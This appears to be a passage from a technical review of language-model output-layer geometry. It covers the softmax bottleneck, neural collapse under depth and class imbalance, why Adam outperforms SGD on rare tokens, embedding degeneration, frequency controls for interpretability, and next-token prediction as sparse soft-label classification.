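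More recent results suggest that the bottleneck mainly affects unlikely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any precision. *SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even random classifier weights allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

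Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that $2k$ dimensions are enough to represent every distribution in which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. This holds because $k$ tokens can tie for the highest score if they form a face of the convex hull of all the token vectors, and in $2k$ dimensions one can arrange any number of points so that every $k$ of them form a face. For GPT-2 this gives $k=384$, while its average loss corresponds to a choice among about 17 tokens, though some contexts are far more ambiguous than average. The result assumes that the earlier layers produce the ideal representation for each context. To allow for errors in those layers, the proof needs more dimensions, by a factor that grows with $\log(K/k)$.

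Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training. The loss gradient contains one number per vocabulary token, and only the part in a $d$-dimensional subspace passes back to the earlier layers. Across five families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, the discarded part had 95 to 99% of the gradient's length. By Pythagoras's theorem, the surviving part still has 14 to 31% of the length. A random 768-dimensional subspace of 50,257 dimensions would keep about 12%, so the measurement mostly reflects the shape of the layer. ResNet-50 loses none of its gradient this way because it has more dimensions than classes.

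Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to match the lowest-rank model's performance after 11 billion. Rank limits both the gradient and the probabilities a model can express, so they also tried an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer with 576 dimensions could represent this language perfectly, yet training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried. However, the training text always contained 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest. This may explain part of the failure.

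### Tokens that can never be the top prediction

If a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the model can never rank that token first. The vector is then a weighted average of other token vectors, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proved this for language models. The token can still have some probability, so sampling can produce it, but always choosing the most likely token never will.

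In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked how often tokens are unreachable. For each token, they first ran a fast search for a representation that ranks it first. Where the search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such a representation or proves that none exists. They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. Almost all of these tokens were rare fragments or corrupted characters, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more transformer language models and again found none.

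This is roughly what we would expect from the geometry. Grivas and colleagues estimate that with 10,000 random token vectors, unreachable tokens disappear at around 30 dimensions, far fewer than any of these models has. In these models, a token therefore becomes unreachable only if training pushes its vector inside the convex hull of the others, which seems to happen only to tokens that almost never appear in the training data.

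### How depth lowers the rank

Even a last layer with enough dimensions for a simplex ETF may not use them all. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied a deep unconstrained features model, which has several weight matrices after the free representations. With more than two layers or two classes, collapse was no longer optimal, because weight decay favoured solutions of lower rank. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended this result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*.

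Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, then removed weight decay and found that depth alone can make the simplex ETF suboptimal. Their logit matrix is $Z = W_L \cdots W_1 H$, where $H$ holds the free representations and $L=1$ is the ordinary model. Without weight decay the loss has no minimum, so they asked which arrangement gives the widest margin for a given total size of the matrices. With $K$ classes and at least $K$ dimensions, the simplex ETF is not the best arrangement if $L=2$ and $K\ge 6$, or if $L\ge 3$ and $K\ge 4$. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

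The cause is that matrices of low rank lose less of their size when multiplied together. Scale all $L+1$ matrices to have a squared length of 1 (the sum of their squared entries). A solution of rank $r$ with equal singular values has $r$ of them in each matrix, each equal to $1/\sqrt{r}$, and multiplication leaves a logit matrix of length $r^{-L/2}$. The simplex has rank $K-1$, so the ratio of its logit length to that of the low-rank solution is

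$$\frac{\|Z_{\text{simplex}}\|}{\|Z_{\text{low rank}}\|}=\Big(\frac{K-1}{r}\Big)^{-L/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially with depth. Four classes are enough to see the effect. The alternative to a tetrahedron is a square, with rank 2. At $L=1$ the tetrahedron has a margin of $\frac13$ and the square $\frac14$. At $L=3$ the tetrahedron has $\frac19$ and the square $\frac18$. The square still has worse angles, but its logits are now long enough to make up for them.

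Garrod and colleagues prove that, under some symmetry assumptions, the best arrangement in the limit of infinite depth is a regular polygon in a plane. This is the softmax code for $d=2$, so extreme depth has the same effect as shrinking the last layer to two dimensions. On MNIST and CIFAR10, adding layers to the classifier on top of a ResNet-20 lowered the rank of the average logits, and lower rank generally went with worse accuracy on new images.

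When $L>1$ and the weights are small, large singular values grow faster than small ones, so early differences widen and the rank falls. Greater width counteracts this. In a very wide network, random initialisation makes the logits start to move almost exactly towards a simplex ETF, with nearly equal singular values. This leaves little difference to amplify, and the simplex has become stable by the time the logits are large.

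Súkeník and colleagues proved that the minimum approaches full collapse as ResNets and transformers become deeper. Their result probably differs from those above because these networks have residual connections, which a plain product of matrices lacks. Garrod and colleagues suspect that such connections help explain why collapse is so common. GPT-2 has them, and it has only one matrix between its last-layer representation and its logits, so the low-rank effect of stacked matrices may be weak there.

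### Output classes and internal features

Networks can also represent more features internally than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. This differs from the crowding of tokens in the last layer, but people often confuse the two because both involve many directions in few dimensions. For example, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) introduces the problem through the token vectors of language models, but its toy model has a different task, which is to reconstruct data that contain several features at once.

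Only one token comes next, so the final layer needs to rank the right tokens above the rest. Two tokens with opposite vectors do not interfere with each other, which is why the cross-polytope works so well. But features inside the network can be present together, and later layers may need to read each of them. If two features with opposite directions are both present, they cancel out. Overlap of either sign causes errors, so the Welch bound is a more natural measure for features than for tokens. Representing more features than dimensions works best when few features are active at a time.

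GPT-2's configuration specifies that 50,257 token vectors share 768 dimensions, but this does not show that the model has superposition. ResNet-50 could represent more than 2,048 properties of a picture in its 2,048 dimensions, even though it has only about half as many classes as dimensions.

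## Unequal token frequencies

The proof that full collapse ends in a simplex ETF assumes that all classes are equally common, but token frequencies vary widely. Under Zipf's law, the $k$-th most frequent word in a text has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that tokens roughly follow this law under each of three common tokenization methods. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens followed it exactly, the most common token would account for about 9% of the training examples, and the 168 most common would account for half.

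Class imbalance is heavy-tailed when rare classes together make up much of the data, as they do here. In an ordinary imbalanced problem, a model can neglect the rare class and still have a low average loss. If 99% of examples belong to one class and 1% to another, a model that learns the common class perfectly but only guesses on the rare one, with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, has an average loss of 0.007. Under Zipf's law, tokens outside the 1,000 most common make up 34% of GPT-2's examples. A model that did no better than chance on these would lose about $\log 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ on each, which would add 3.7 to its average loss. That is more than GPT-2's total loss of 2.85, so a language model can't reach a good average while neglecting its rare classes.

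### Minority collapse and SELI

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, worked out how imbalance changes the geometry at the end of training. Their layer-peeled model replaces the penalties in the unconstrained features model with fixed limits on the average squared lengths of the classifier weights and representations. Some classes have $n_A$ examples each and the rest have $n_B$, and the imbalance ratio is $R = n_A/n_B$. The optimum no longer has a simple formula, so they rewrote the problem as a convex one, whose unknowns are the inner products between class means and classifier weights, and solved it numerically.

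As $R$ grows, the weight vectors of the rare classes turn towards one another, and at a finite threshold they merge into a single vector. This is called minority collapse. The network then gives all rare classes the same probability on every input. The collapse happens because the common classes dominate the loss, so using the limited length to separate them reduces the loss more than using it to separate the rare classes. Tighter limits on length lower the threshold, as does stronger weight decay in real networks.

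Fang and colleagues then found minority collapse in VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, and their theoretical model closely predicted the threshold for a 13-layer VGG. In some cases, collapse required extreme imbalance. With seven common and three rare classes on CIFAR10, the rare classes' weights in an 18-layer ResNet merged only at $R=5{,}000$, which leaves one picture per rare class.

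The original proof covers only the limit of infinite $R$. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) found the exact threshold for minority collapse, and *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) did the same for representations without negative entries. Hong and Ling also argue that imbalance matters less as the amount of data grows, which would make minority collapse less likely in a model trained on billions of tokens.

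A network with merged classes still makes errors on its training data. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, instead studied networks trained far past zero error with almost no weight decay. They proved that in the widest-margin solution, whatever the class sizes, the network gives each example a score of $1-\frac1K$ for its own class and $-\frac1K$ for every other class, up to a common factor. They call this geometry simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI).

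The scores are as symmetric as in a simplex ETF, but the vectors behind them are not. A score is an inner product, so a network can reach it with long weights and short representations or the other way round. A common class has one weight vector and many representations, so it is cheaper to lengthen the weights. If half of the classes are $R$ times as large as the other half, and $s=\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$, the formulas for the cosines between classifier weights simplify to

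$$\cos(\text{rare, rare}) = \frac{s-2}{K-2+s}, \qquad \cos(\text{common, common}) = \frac{s-2\sqrt{R}}{(K-2)\sqrt{R}+s}.$$

Both cosines equal $-\frac{1}{K-1}$ when $R=1$. For four classes with 50, 50, 5 and 5 examples, a tetrahedron would give every pair of weight vectors a cosine of $-0.33$. Under SELI, the cosine is $-0.46$ between the two common classes and $+0.08$ between the two rare ones, and the common classes' weight vectors are 1.4 times as long as the rare classes'.

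Both theories therefore predict that rare classes resemble one another, regardless of their content. Under minority collapse, a rare breed of dog and a rare kind of lorry have identical weights. Under SELI, the degree of resemblance depends strongly on the number of classes. With $R=1{,}000$, two rare classes have a cosine of 0.67 if there are ten classes, but only 0.02 if there are a thousand. If rare tokens in a language model have large cosines, SELI is probably not the reason.

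Trained networks fit SELI only loosely. On three imbalanced datasets, an 18-layer ResNet came closer to SELI than to a simplex ETF, but the fit worsened as imbalance grew and was worse for representations than for weights. With imbalanced classes, unlike balanced ones, any fixed amount of weight decay also changes the geometry. Both theories assume roughly as many dimensions as classes and one label per input. For GPT-2, they can suggest the direction of token frequency's effect but not its size.

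### Word frequencies in image models

These theories describe the end of training, which language models never reach. Kunstner and colleagues studied training before that point, asking why Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, beats stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by a large margin on text but only a small one on images. SGD changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients.

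They first trained the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each held a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss on every group. SGD made little or no progress on the rare tokens, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training.

Text, transformers and unequal frequencies could each explain this. To separate them, Kunstner and colleagues gave image datasets the frequencies of language:

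- To the ten MNIST digits, with about 5,000 pictures each, they added 10,240 new classes of five pictures each. They made these by copying digits and drawing one of 1,024 barcodes in the corner, so that the digit and the barcode together determined the class. The rare classes held half of the data. A small convolutional network trained with gradient descent learned almost nothing about that half, while Adam made progress on both. On the barcoded pictures alone, where classes are balanced, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes themselves were not hard to learn.
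- From ImageNet they took 1,300 pictures of the first class, 650 of the second, and so on in proportion to $1/k$. An 18-layer ResNet learned the rare classes much more slowly with SGD than with Adam. On a balanced subset of about the same size, the two performed similarly.
- A vision transformer behaved in the same way. Adam and SGD performed similarly on the full, balanced ImageNet, and a gap opened on the $1/k$ version.
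- A linear model showed the gap even on random inputs with labels that had nothing to do with them, so there was nothing to learn except the individual examples.

This is unusually good evidence about transfer between the two kinds of network. Adam's advantage had seemed to separate language models from image classifiers, but it appeared in image classifiers when their class frequencies were made unequal, and a transformer trained without unequal frequencies did not show it. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only cause of the advantage. They mostly measured training loss, although GPT-2's loss on new text showed the same pattern.

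### Why gradient descent is slow on rare classes

A toy problem shows the mechanism. Give each class $k$ a single parameter $w_k$ with loss $\frac12 w_k^2$, and weight these losses by the class frequencies $\pi_k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is then $\pi_k w_k$. Each step of size $\alpha$ multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\alpha\pi_k$, so after $t$ steps

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

With a step size of $\alpha = 1/\pi_1$, the most common class reaches its minimum in one step. A class 1,000 times rarer has $\alpha\pi_k = 0.001$, so after 100 steps $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$ of its initial distance to the minimum remains. It needs about 4,600 steps to get within 1% of that distance. A larger step size can at most double this speed, because above $2/\pi_1$ the parameter of the most common class overshoots by more at each step.

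Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient:

$$w_k^{(t)} = w_k^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\frac{\pi_k w_k^{(t-1)}}{|\pi_k w_k^{(t-1)}|}.$$

The frequency cancels, so if every parameter starts at 1 and $\alpha=0.01$, every class reaches its minimum after 100 steps, then jitters around it unless the steps shrink. Adam works in much the same way because it divides by a running average of the gradient's size, and a gradient 1,000 times smaller has a running average 1,000 times smaller. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small transformer, sign descent did about as well as Adam. Gradient descent with steps of a fixed total length helped much less, so the benefit comes from how each step is divided among the parameters.

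However, imbalance alone is not enough to slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues give a counterexample in which all inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network normally learns a common class fast because the examples in that class share a direction, so their gradients add up. If no two examples overlap, their gradients don't add up, and the network learns each example at the same speed whatever the size of its class. In their test, gradient descent did not slow down on rare classes when the inputs were random and centred on zero in 2,304 dimensions, but it did when the random inputs had a shared positive mean. Language models resemble the second case because the representations inside a transformer point in similar directions, more so in deeper layers.

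### Newer optimisers and the cost of Adam

More recent work suggests that Adam only partly solves the problem. Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole, with steps of about equal size in all of its main directions. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), a model trained with Muon learned even the rare classes of an artificial knowledge task almost completely within 5,000 steps, while one trained with Adam remained worse on rare classes than on common ones. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports faster learning with Muon on both frequent and rare tokens of TinyStories. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) varied the imbalance of artificial text. As the imbalance increased, a measure of the loss's curvature along the optimiser's path rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon.

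Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, are more cautious about Muon. On text, image and tabular data, both Muon and a variant of Adam performed better than SGD on minority classes, but which of the two did better depended on the problem.

Adam learns rare tokens quickly, but it can also underestimate their probability. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that a rare token's score gets a small push down at each step without the token and a large push up when it occurs. SGD adds these pushes up, and they balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Adam divides them by the running average, which is largest just after the token has occurred, so the push up shrinks a lot and the later pushes down shrink less and less.

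For a token that occurs at regular intervals, and for Adam without momentum, Kar calculates where this ends. Let $\kappa$ be the number of steps between occurrences divided by the number of steps over which the running average decays. When the intervals are long, the ratio of the token's final probability to its true frequency is

$$\rho(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)},$$

which is 0.77 for $\kappa=1$ and 0.03 for $\kappa=10$. A lower learning rate does not change this. In a small language model trained on an artificial language, Adam gave rare tokens typically about 7% of their true frequency when the average decayed quickly, and about 94% when it decayed slowly. Large models train on batches of millions of tokens, so Kar expects the bias to affect only their very rarest tokens, though it may matter more in fine-tuning with small batches.

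### The shared direction of rare tokens

Optimisers also affect quantities that interpretability researchers measure directly, such as the lengths of token vectors and the cosines between them. The best-known example is representation degeneration. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) described it in a transformer that translates English into German. The transformer's token vectors lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine, whereas the classifier weights of a small network trained on MNIST were spread around the origin.

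Gao and colleagues explain the cone by considering a token that never occurs. Training pushes the token's vector away from the representation $h$ of every context. If some direction has a negative inner product with every representation, the loss keeps falling as the vector moves in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the representations does not contain the origin, and Gao and colleagues argue that the normalisation in transformers makes this almost certain. Rare tokens are all absent from nearly all contexts, so their vectors move in similar directions. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) argues that the rare tokens then degrade the vectors of common ones too, and tests this by freezing the rare vectors for the first part of training.

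Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found this explanation incomplete. The gradient for token $k$ is $(p_k - 1)h$ if it is the correct token and $p_k h$ if it is not. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradients of all tokens add up to zero:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{w_k} L = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k - 1\Big)h = 0.$$

Under SGD, the updates to all token vectors sum to zero, so their mean never moves. Rare tokens can move together only if common tokens move the other way. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. This average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens relative to those of common ones. The updates no longer cancel, so the mean drifts.

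Coupled Adam removes this effect by using one average for the whole vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained GPT-2-style models with each optimiser, using three model sizes and three amounts of OpenWebText. The ranges below cover all nine combinations.

| | Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean vector, relative to the average token vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Correlation between a token's vector length and its frequency | −0.66 to −0.47 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
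| Correlation between cosines and ratings of word similarity | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Loss on new text | 2.68 to 3.14 | 2.65 to 3.12 |

If all vectors are equally long, the average cosine over all pairs is the square of the ratio in the first row, so Adam's values correspond to roughly 0.4 to 0.67. In the second row, even the sign depends on the optimiser. Rare tokens tend to have longer vectors under Adam, whereas common tokens do under Coupled Adam, as SELI would predict. Vector length is therefore a poor measure of how important a token is to a model or how well the model has learned it.

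A large average cosine does not mean that a model confuses its tokens, either. Adding the same vector $u$ to every $w_k$ raises every score by $u\cdot h$, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. As Kar notes, the drift then has no effect on predictions if the last layer has its own weights and no weight decay. The drift can matter in the many language models, including GPT-2, that use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them.

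Gao and colleagues thought the cone was harmful, so they added a penalty on the cosines between the vectors, which lowered perplexity on a small Wikipedia dataset by 2.0 points. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty does not reliably prevent degeneration.

### Telling frequency from meaning

The third row of the table shows how badly frequency can mislead. A researcher who compared cosines in the Adam models with ratings of word similarity would conclude that the models know almost nothing about which words are alike. The Coupled Adam models predict text about equally well, and their cosines fit the ratings far better. (Some of the improvement may be real, since the two optimisers produce different models.)

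Frequency can also make unrelated tokens look similar in meaning. Suppose each rare token's vector has a part of length 0.8 that all rare tokens share and a part of length 0.6 of its own, while common tokens lack the shared part. Two unrelated rare tokens then have a cosine of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and two unrelated common tokens have a cosine of about zero. If a researcher compares the names of rare medicines with everyday words, the medicines will form a tight cluster, and the researcher might conclude that the model represents medicine as a category. But rare surnames would cluster just as tightly, as would a mixture of the two. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that tokens of similar frequency occupy the same regions in real models.

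Subtracting the mean of all token vectors, a common remedy, may not be enough. If half of the tokens in the example are rare, the mean contains only half of the shared part. After the subtraction, two unrelated rare tokens still have a cosine of 0.31, and the common tokens also share a direction, opposite to that of the rare ones.

A frequency-matched control is safer. For each medicine, the researcher picks an unrelated token that occurs about as often in the training text, then compares the average cosine within each group. If both groups average 0.64, the cluster reflects frequency. If the medicines average 0.75 and the controls 0.64, the difference is evidence that meaning also contributes. When the training text isn't public, a token's number in the vocabulary is a rough substitute for its frequency, because common tokens usually have low numbers. The same control is useful for single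 neurons, some of which respond to token frequency itself. ImageNet classes are nearly equal in size, so work on ImageNet rarely needs this control, and methods developed there may well lack it.

A matched control only compares tokens within one model. Loss reweighting tests the cause by training a second model in which each example's loss is weighted according to its class. A weight of $1/\pi_k$ gives every class the same total influence. If a similarity between rare classes disappears in the second model, their frequency probably produced it. Zhao's 2025 thesis, *The implicit geometry of language*, gives a reason to expect such changes. In its simplified model, networks first learn the distinctions that account for most of the variation in which tokens follow which contexts. On MNIST with unequal classes, these early distinctions concerned the common classes. Reweighting makes the distinctions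 more equal in size, so the network learns those involving under-represented classes sooner.

Full reweighting is often too strong in practice. Kunstner and colleagues found that weights of $1/\pi_k$ did not help SGD on some problems, while the milder $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ consistently did. Fang and colleagues repeated the images of rare classes, which has much the same effect as reweighting. On FashionMNIST with five rare classes and $R=1{,}000$, repeating images raised an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on those classes from 34% to 53%. But the best accuracy never came from repeating them 1,000 times, which would have balanced the classes completely.

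Reweighting has the further drawback of changing the correct predictions in language models, which it does not do for images with only one label. When a context has several possible continuations, the reweighted loss is lowest when each token's probability is proportional to its frequency in that context times its weight. Suppose a common token follows a context 90% of the time and a token 100 times rarer overall follows it 10% of the time. With weights of $1/\pi_k$, the best prediction for the rare token rises from 10% to 92%. The reweighted model has therefore learned a different task, and its representations may differ for that reason alone. Coupled Adam avoids this problem because it changes how the optimiser treats rare tokens without changing the correct predictions.

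## Contexts with several correct next tokens

Full collapse also requires that no input occurs with two different labels, and language data routinely violate this requirement. Part of a language model's training error therefore comes from ambiguity. If a context has several continuations in the training data, a single top prediction can match only one of them, however good the model is. The rest of the error comes from incomplete fitting, which a larger network or longer training could reduce.

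### The entropy floor

In the earlier example, a comma follows its context three times in four, which gives a floor of about 0.56. Here we assume that the word "there" follows the rest of the time. The table compares four models that assign different probabilities to the comma and the remaining probability to "there".

| Probability of the comma | Training error | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
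| 0.40 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 25% | 1.16 | 0.60 |

The last three models have the same training error, although one of them fits the data perfectly and another has twice the necessary loss. The loss separates the two sources better. Group the training examples into $m$ distinct contexts, and let $\pi_j$ be the share of examples with context $j$. Let $p_{j,z}$ be the frequency with which token $z$ follows that context, and $q_{j,z}$ the probability that the model gives it. The loss is then

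$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j\sum_z p_{j,z}\log p_{j,z}\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j\sum_z p_{j,z}\log\frac{p_{j,z}}{q_{j,z}}.$$

The first sum is the entropy floor, which depends only on the data. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the predictions. It is zero only if they agree everywhere, so it measures incomplete fitting. The same split applies to image classifiers with probability distributions as targets, as *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) notes. (The floor on a given training set falls as contexts get longer, since long contexts almost never repeat, as Zhao and colleagues stress.)

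### Sparse soft labels

Thrampoulidis describes next-token prediction as classification with sparse soft labels. A soft label is a probability distribution over the classes, used as the training target, whereas a one-hot label puts all the probability on one class. A context's soft label consists of the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. It is sparse because most tokens in the vocabulary never follow that context. For example, "run" does not follow "She is excellent at her role as a".

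Image classifiers sometimes have soft labels too, and Thrampoulidis mentions three sources. Researchers can average the labels of several annotators, train one network on the output probabilities of another (distillation), or move a little probability from the labelled class to all the others (label smoothing). Only averaging normally produces zeros. A softmax never outputs zero, so no finite scores can match a sparse label, but they can match a smoothed one. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network matches this exactly when the labelled class's score exceeds each of the others by $\log 91\approx 4.5$, and no further change can lower the loss.

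To see the effect, suppose the example above also includes a third token, "dog", that never follows the context. Suppose the scores of the comma and "there" already differ by the right amount, $\log 3\approx 1.10$, and the score of "dog" is lower than that of "there" by $g$. The loss is then the floor plus $\log(1+e^{-g}/4)$. Any increase in $g$ lowers the loss slightly, so training keeps lowering the score of "dog" relative to the other two scores, while the difference between those two stays the same.

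Thrampoulidis proved that this happens in linear models, where the representations $h_j$ of the contexts are fixed and training changes only the classifier weights. The loss can approach its floor if two conditions hold:

- Some weights give every pair of observed tokens the right odds, so that $(w_z-w_{z'})\cdot h_j=\log(p_{j,z}/p_{j,z'})$ whenever both $z$ and $z'$ follow context $j$.
- Some weights separate observed from unobserved tokens. They give all tokens that follow context $j$ the same score, and every other token a score at least 1 lower.

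Adding a growing multiple $\gamma$ of the second set of weights to the first doesn't change the odds between observed tokens, and the distance between the loss and its floor shrinks roughly like $e^{-\gamma}$. Gradient descent with a small enough step finds a solution of this form from any starting point. The score differences between observed tokens converge to their log-odds, while the gap between observed and unobserved tokens grows without limit. The weights grow in the direction that gives the widest margin between these two groups. For given representations, this direction depends on which tokens follow which contexts, but not on how often they do.

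In a small example, Thrampoulidis placed three contexts in two dimensions, each with three possible next words out of five. One word follows only one context, and its weight vector points almost the same way as that context's representation. Each of the other words follows two contexts, and its vector lies between their representations. The wider the angle between those representations, the longer the vector has to be. So the length of a token's vector may partly reflect how varied its contexts are, as well as its frequency and the optimiser.

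Both conditions hold if the representations are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. No language model has close to that many dimensions. But this requirement is sufficient, not necessary. It also assumes fixed representations, whereas a network can change its representations until the conditions hold. The proof covers plain gradient descent but not Adam.

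### Two parts of the score matrix

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* lets the representations move as well. Its model is the unconstrained features model with one free vector per distinct context and a sparse soft label as the target. The analysis follows the minimum as weight decay shrinks to zero, which stands in for very long training. (Theorists have proved this equivalence in some convex problems, but here it is an assumption.)

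A given score matrix $Z=WH$ can arise from many pairs of $W$ and $H$, and the smallest weight-decay penalty among them is proportional to the nuclear norm of $Z$, the sum of its singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm favours matrices of low rank. As weight decay vanishes, the optimal scores split into two parts,

$$Z\approx Z^{\text{in}}+R\,Z^{\text{mm}},\qquad R\to\infty.$$

The finite part $Z^{\text{in}}$ is sparse. It has entries only where a token actually follows a context, and it sets the odds between those tokens. The growing part $Z^{\text{mm}}$ separates observed from unobserved tokens with the smallest possible nuclear norm, and the frequencies do not affect it. Because only $Z^{\text{mm}}$ grows, it eventually determines the directions of the token vectors and the context representations.

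It follows that the representations of two contexts with the same set of next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies differ. The paper calls this subspace collapse. The model can still make different predictions for the two contexts. For example, one context might precede a comma 75% of the time and "there" 25% of the time, while another precedes them 10% and 90% of the time. If their representations are $(r,\,0.55)$ and $(r,\,-1.10)$, and the vector of the comma minus that of "there" is $(0,\,2)$, then the score differences are $1.10$ and $-2.20$, which are the correct log-odds for any $r$. The cosine between the representations is 0.72 at $r=2$ and 0.997 at $r=20$. A researcher looking only at the cosine would conclude that the model does not distinguish the two contexts, although its predictions for them are nearly opposite.

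Unlike in neural collapse, where all members of a class come together, contexts come together only if they have the same *set* of next tokens. The contexts that precede a comma have many different sets, so some spread within the class "comma" must remain.

One special case has an exact solution. Let there be $V$ tokens, and let every possible set of $k$ tokens be the set of next tokens for exactly one context. The token vectors then form a simplex ETF, and each context points along the sum of the vectors of its next tokens. If two contexts share $s$ next tokens, their cosine is

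$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{s-k^2/V}{k-k^2/V}.$$

With ten tokens and sets of three, the cosine is $-0.43$ for contexts that share no next token, $0.05$ for one shared token, $0.52$ for two and $1$ for all three. With $k=1$, the formula gives $-\frac{1}{V-1}$ for any two contexts with different next tokens, as in ordinary neural collapse. When $k>1$, contexts can share some but not all of their next tokens, so similarities that ordinary neural collapse would erase remain at the minimum.

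### Predicting the geometry from the data

Computing $Z^{\text{mm}}$ for real text takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes a shortcut based on a table $S$. The table has one row per token and one column per context, with a 1 where the token follows the context and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred table $\tilde S$. The cosines between its columns predict those between context representations, and the cosines between its rows predict those between token vectors. Contexts should be similar if they share many next tokens, and tokens should be similar if they follow many of the same contexts. $\tilde S$ requires no training. It equals $Z^{\text{mm}}$ in the symmetric case above, but in general it is only an approximation.

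The main test used a simplified version of TinyStories with a vocabulary of 104 words. It had about 3,050 examples but only about 400 distinct contexts, each five words long. Its entropy floor was 1.02, equivalent to an even choice among fewer than three words. The team trained a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the floor. The cosines between its representations formed much the same pattern as those in the unconstrained features model, the theoretical solution and the shortcut. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" lay close together. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar vectors, as did adjectives such as "clever" and "furry".

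The data favoured the theory, however. To get enough contexts with identical sets of next tokens, the team replaced words in frequent contexts from the stories with synonyms. Contexts made from the same original may also share some words, which could bring their representations together for a reason other than their shared next tokens.

Three further experiments relaxed the set-up:

- A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 unaltered stories, with 128 tokens and about 100,000 distinct six-token contexts, also showed subspace collapse. The comparison used ten sets of more than two next tokens, with ten contexts for each. But the team saw no visible structure in the cosines between token vectors.
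- An eight-layer transformer learned to predict every character of 200 stories from up to 16 preceding ones. The shortcut matched its representations only coarsely. Contexts with the same last characters were similar even when their sets of next characters differed.
- A network without attention, about eight times as large as the four-layer transformer, reproduced the coarse pattern on the simplified stories but not the fine one. Its loss stayed about 0.01 above the floor.

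The second experiment is the closest to ordinary language modelling, and the theory did worst there. The theory leaves out the content of a context, just as the original unconstrained features model leaves out the images. The team could not tell whether the network was too small to separate contexts with similar endings or had not finished training.

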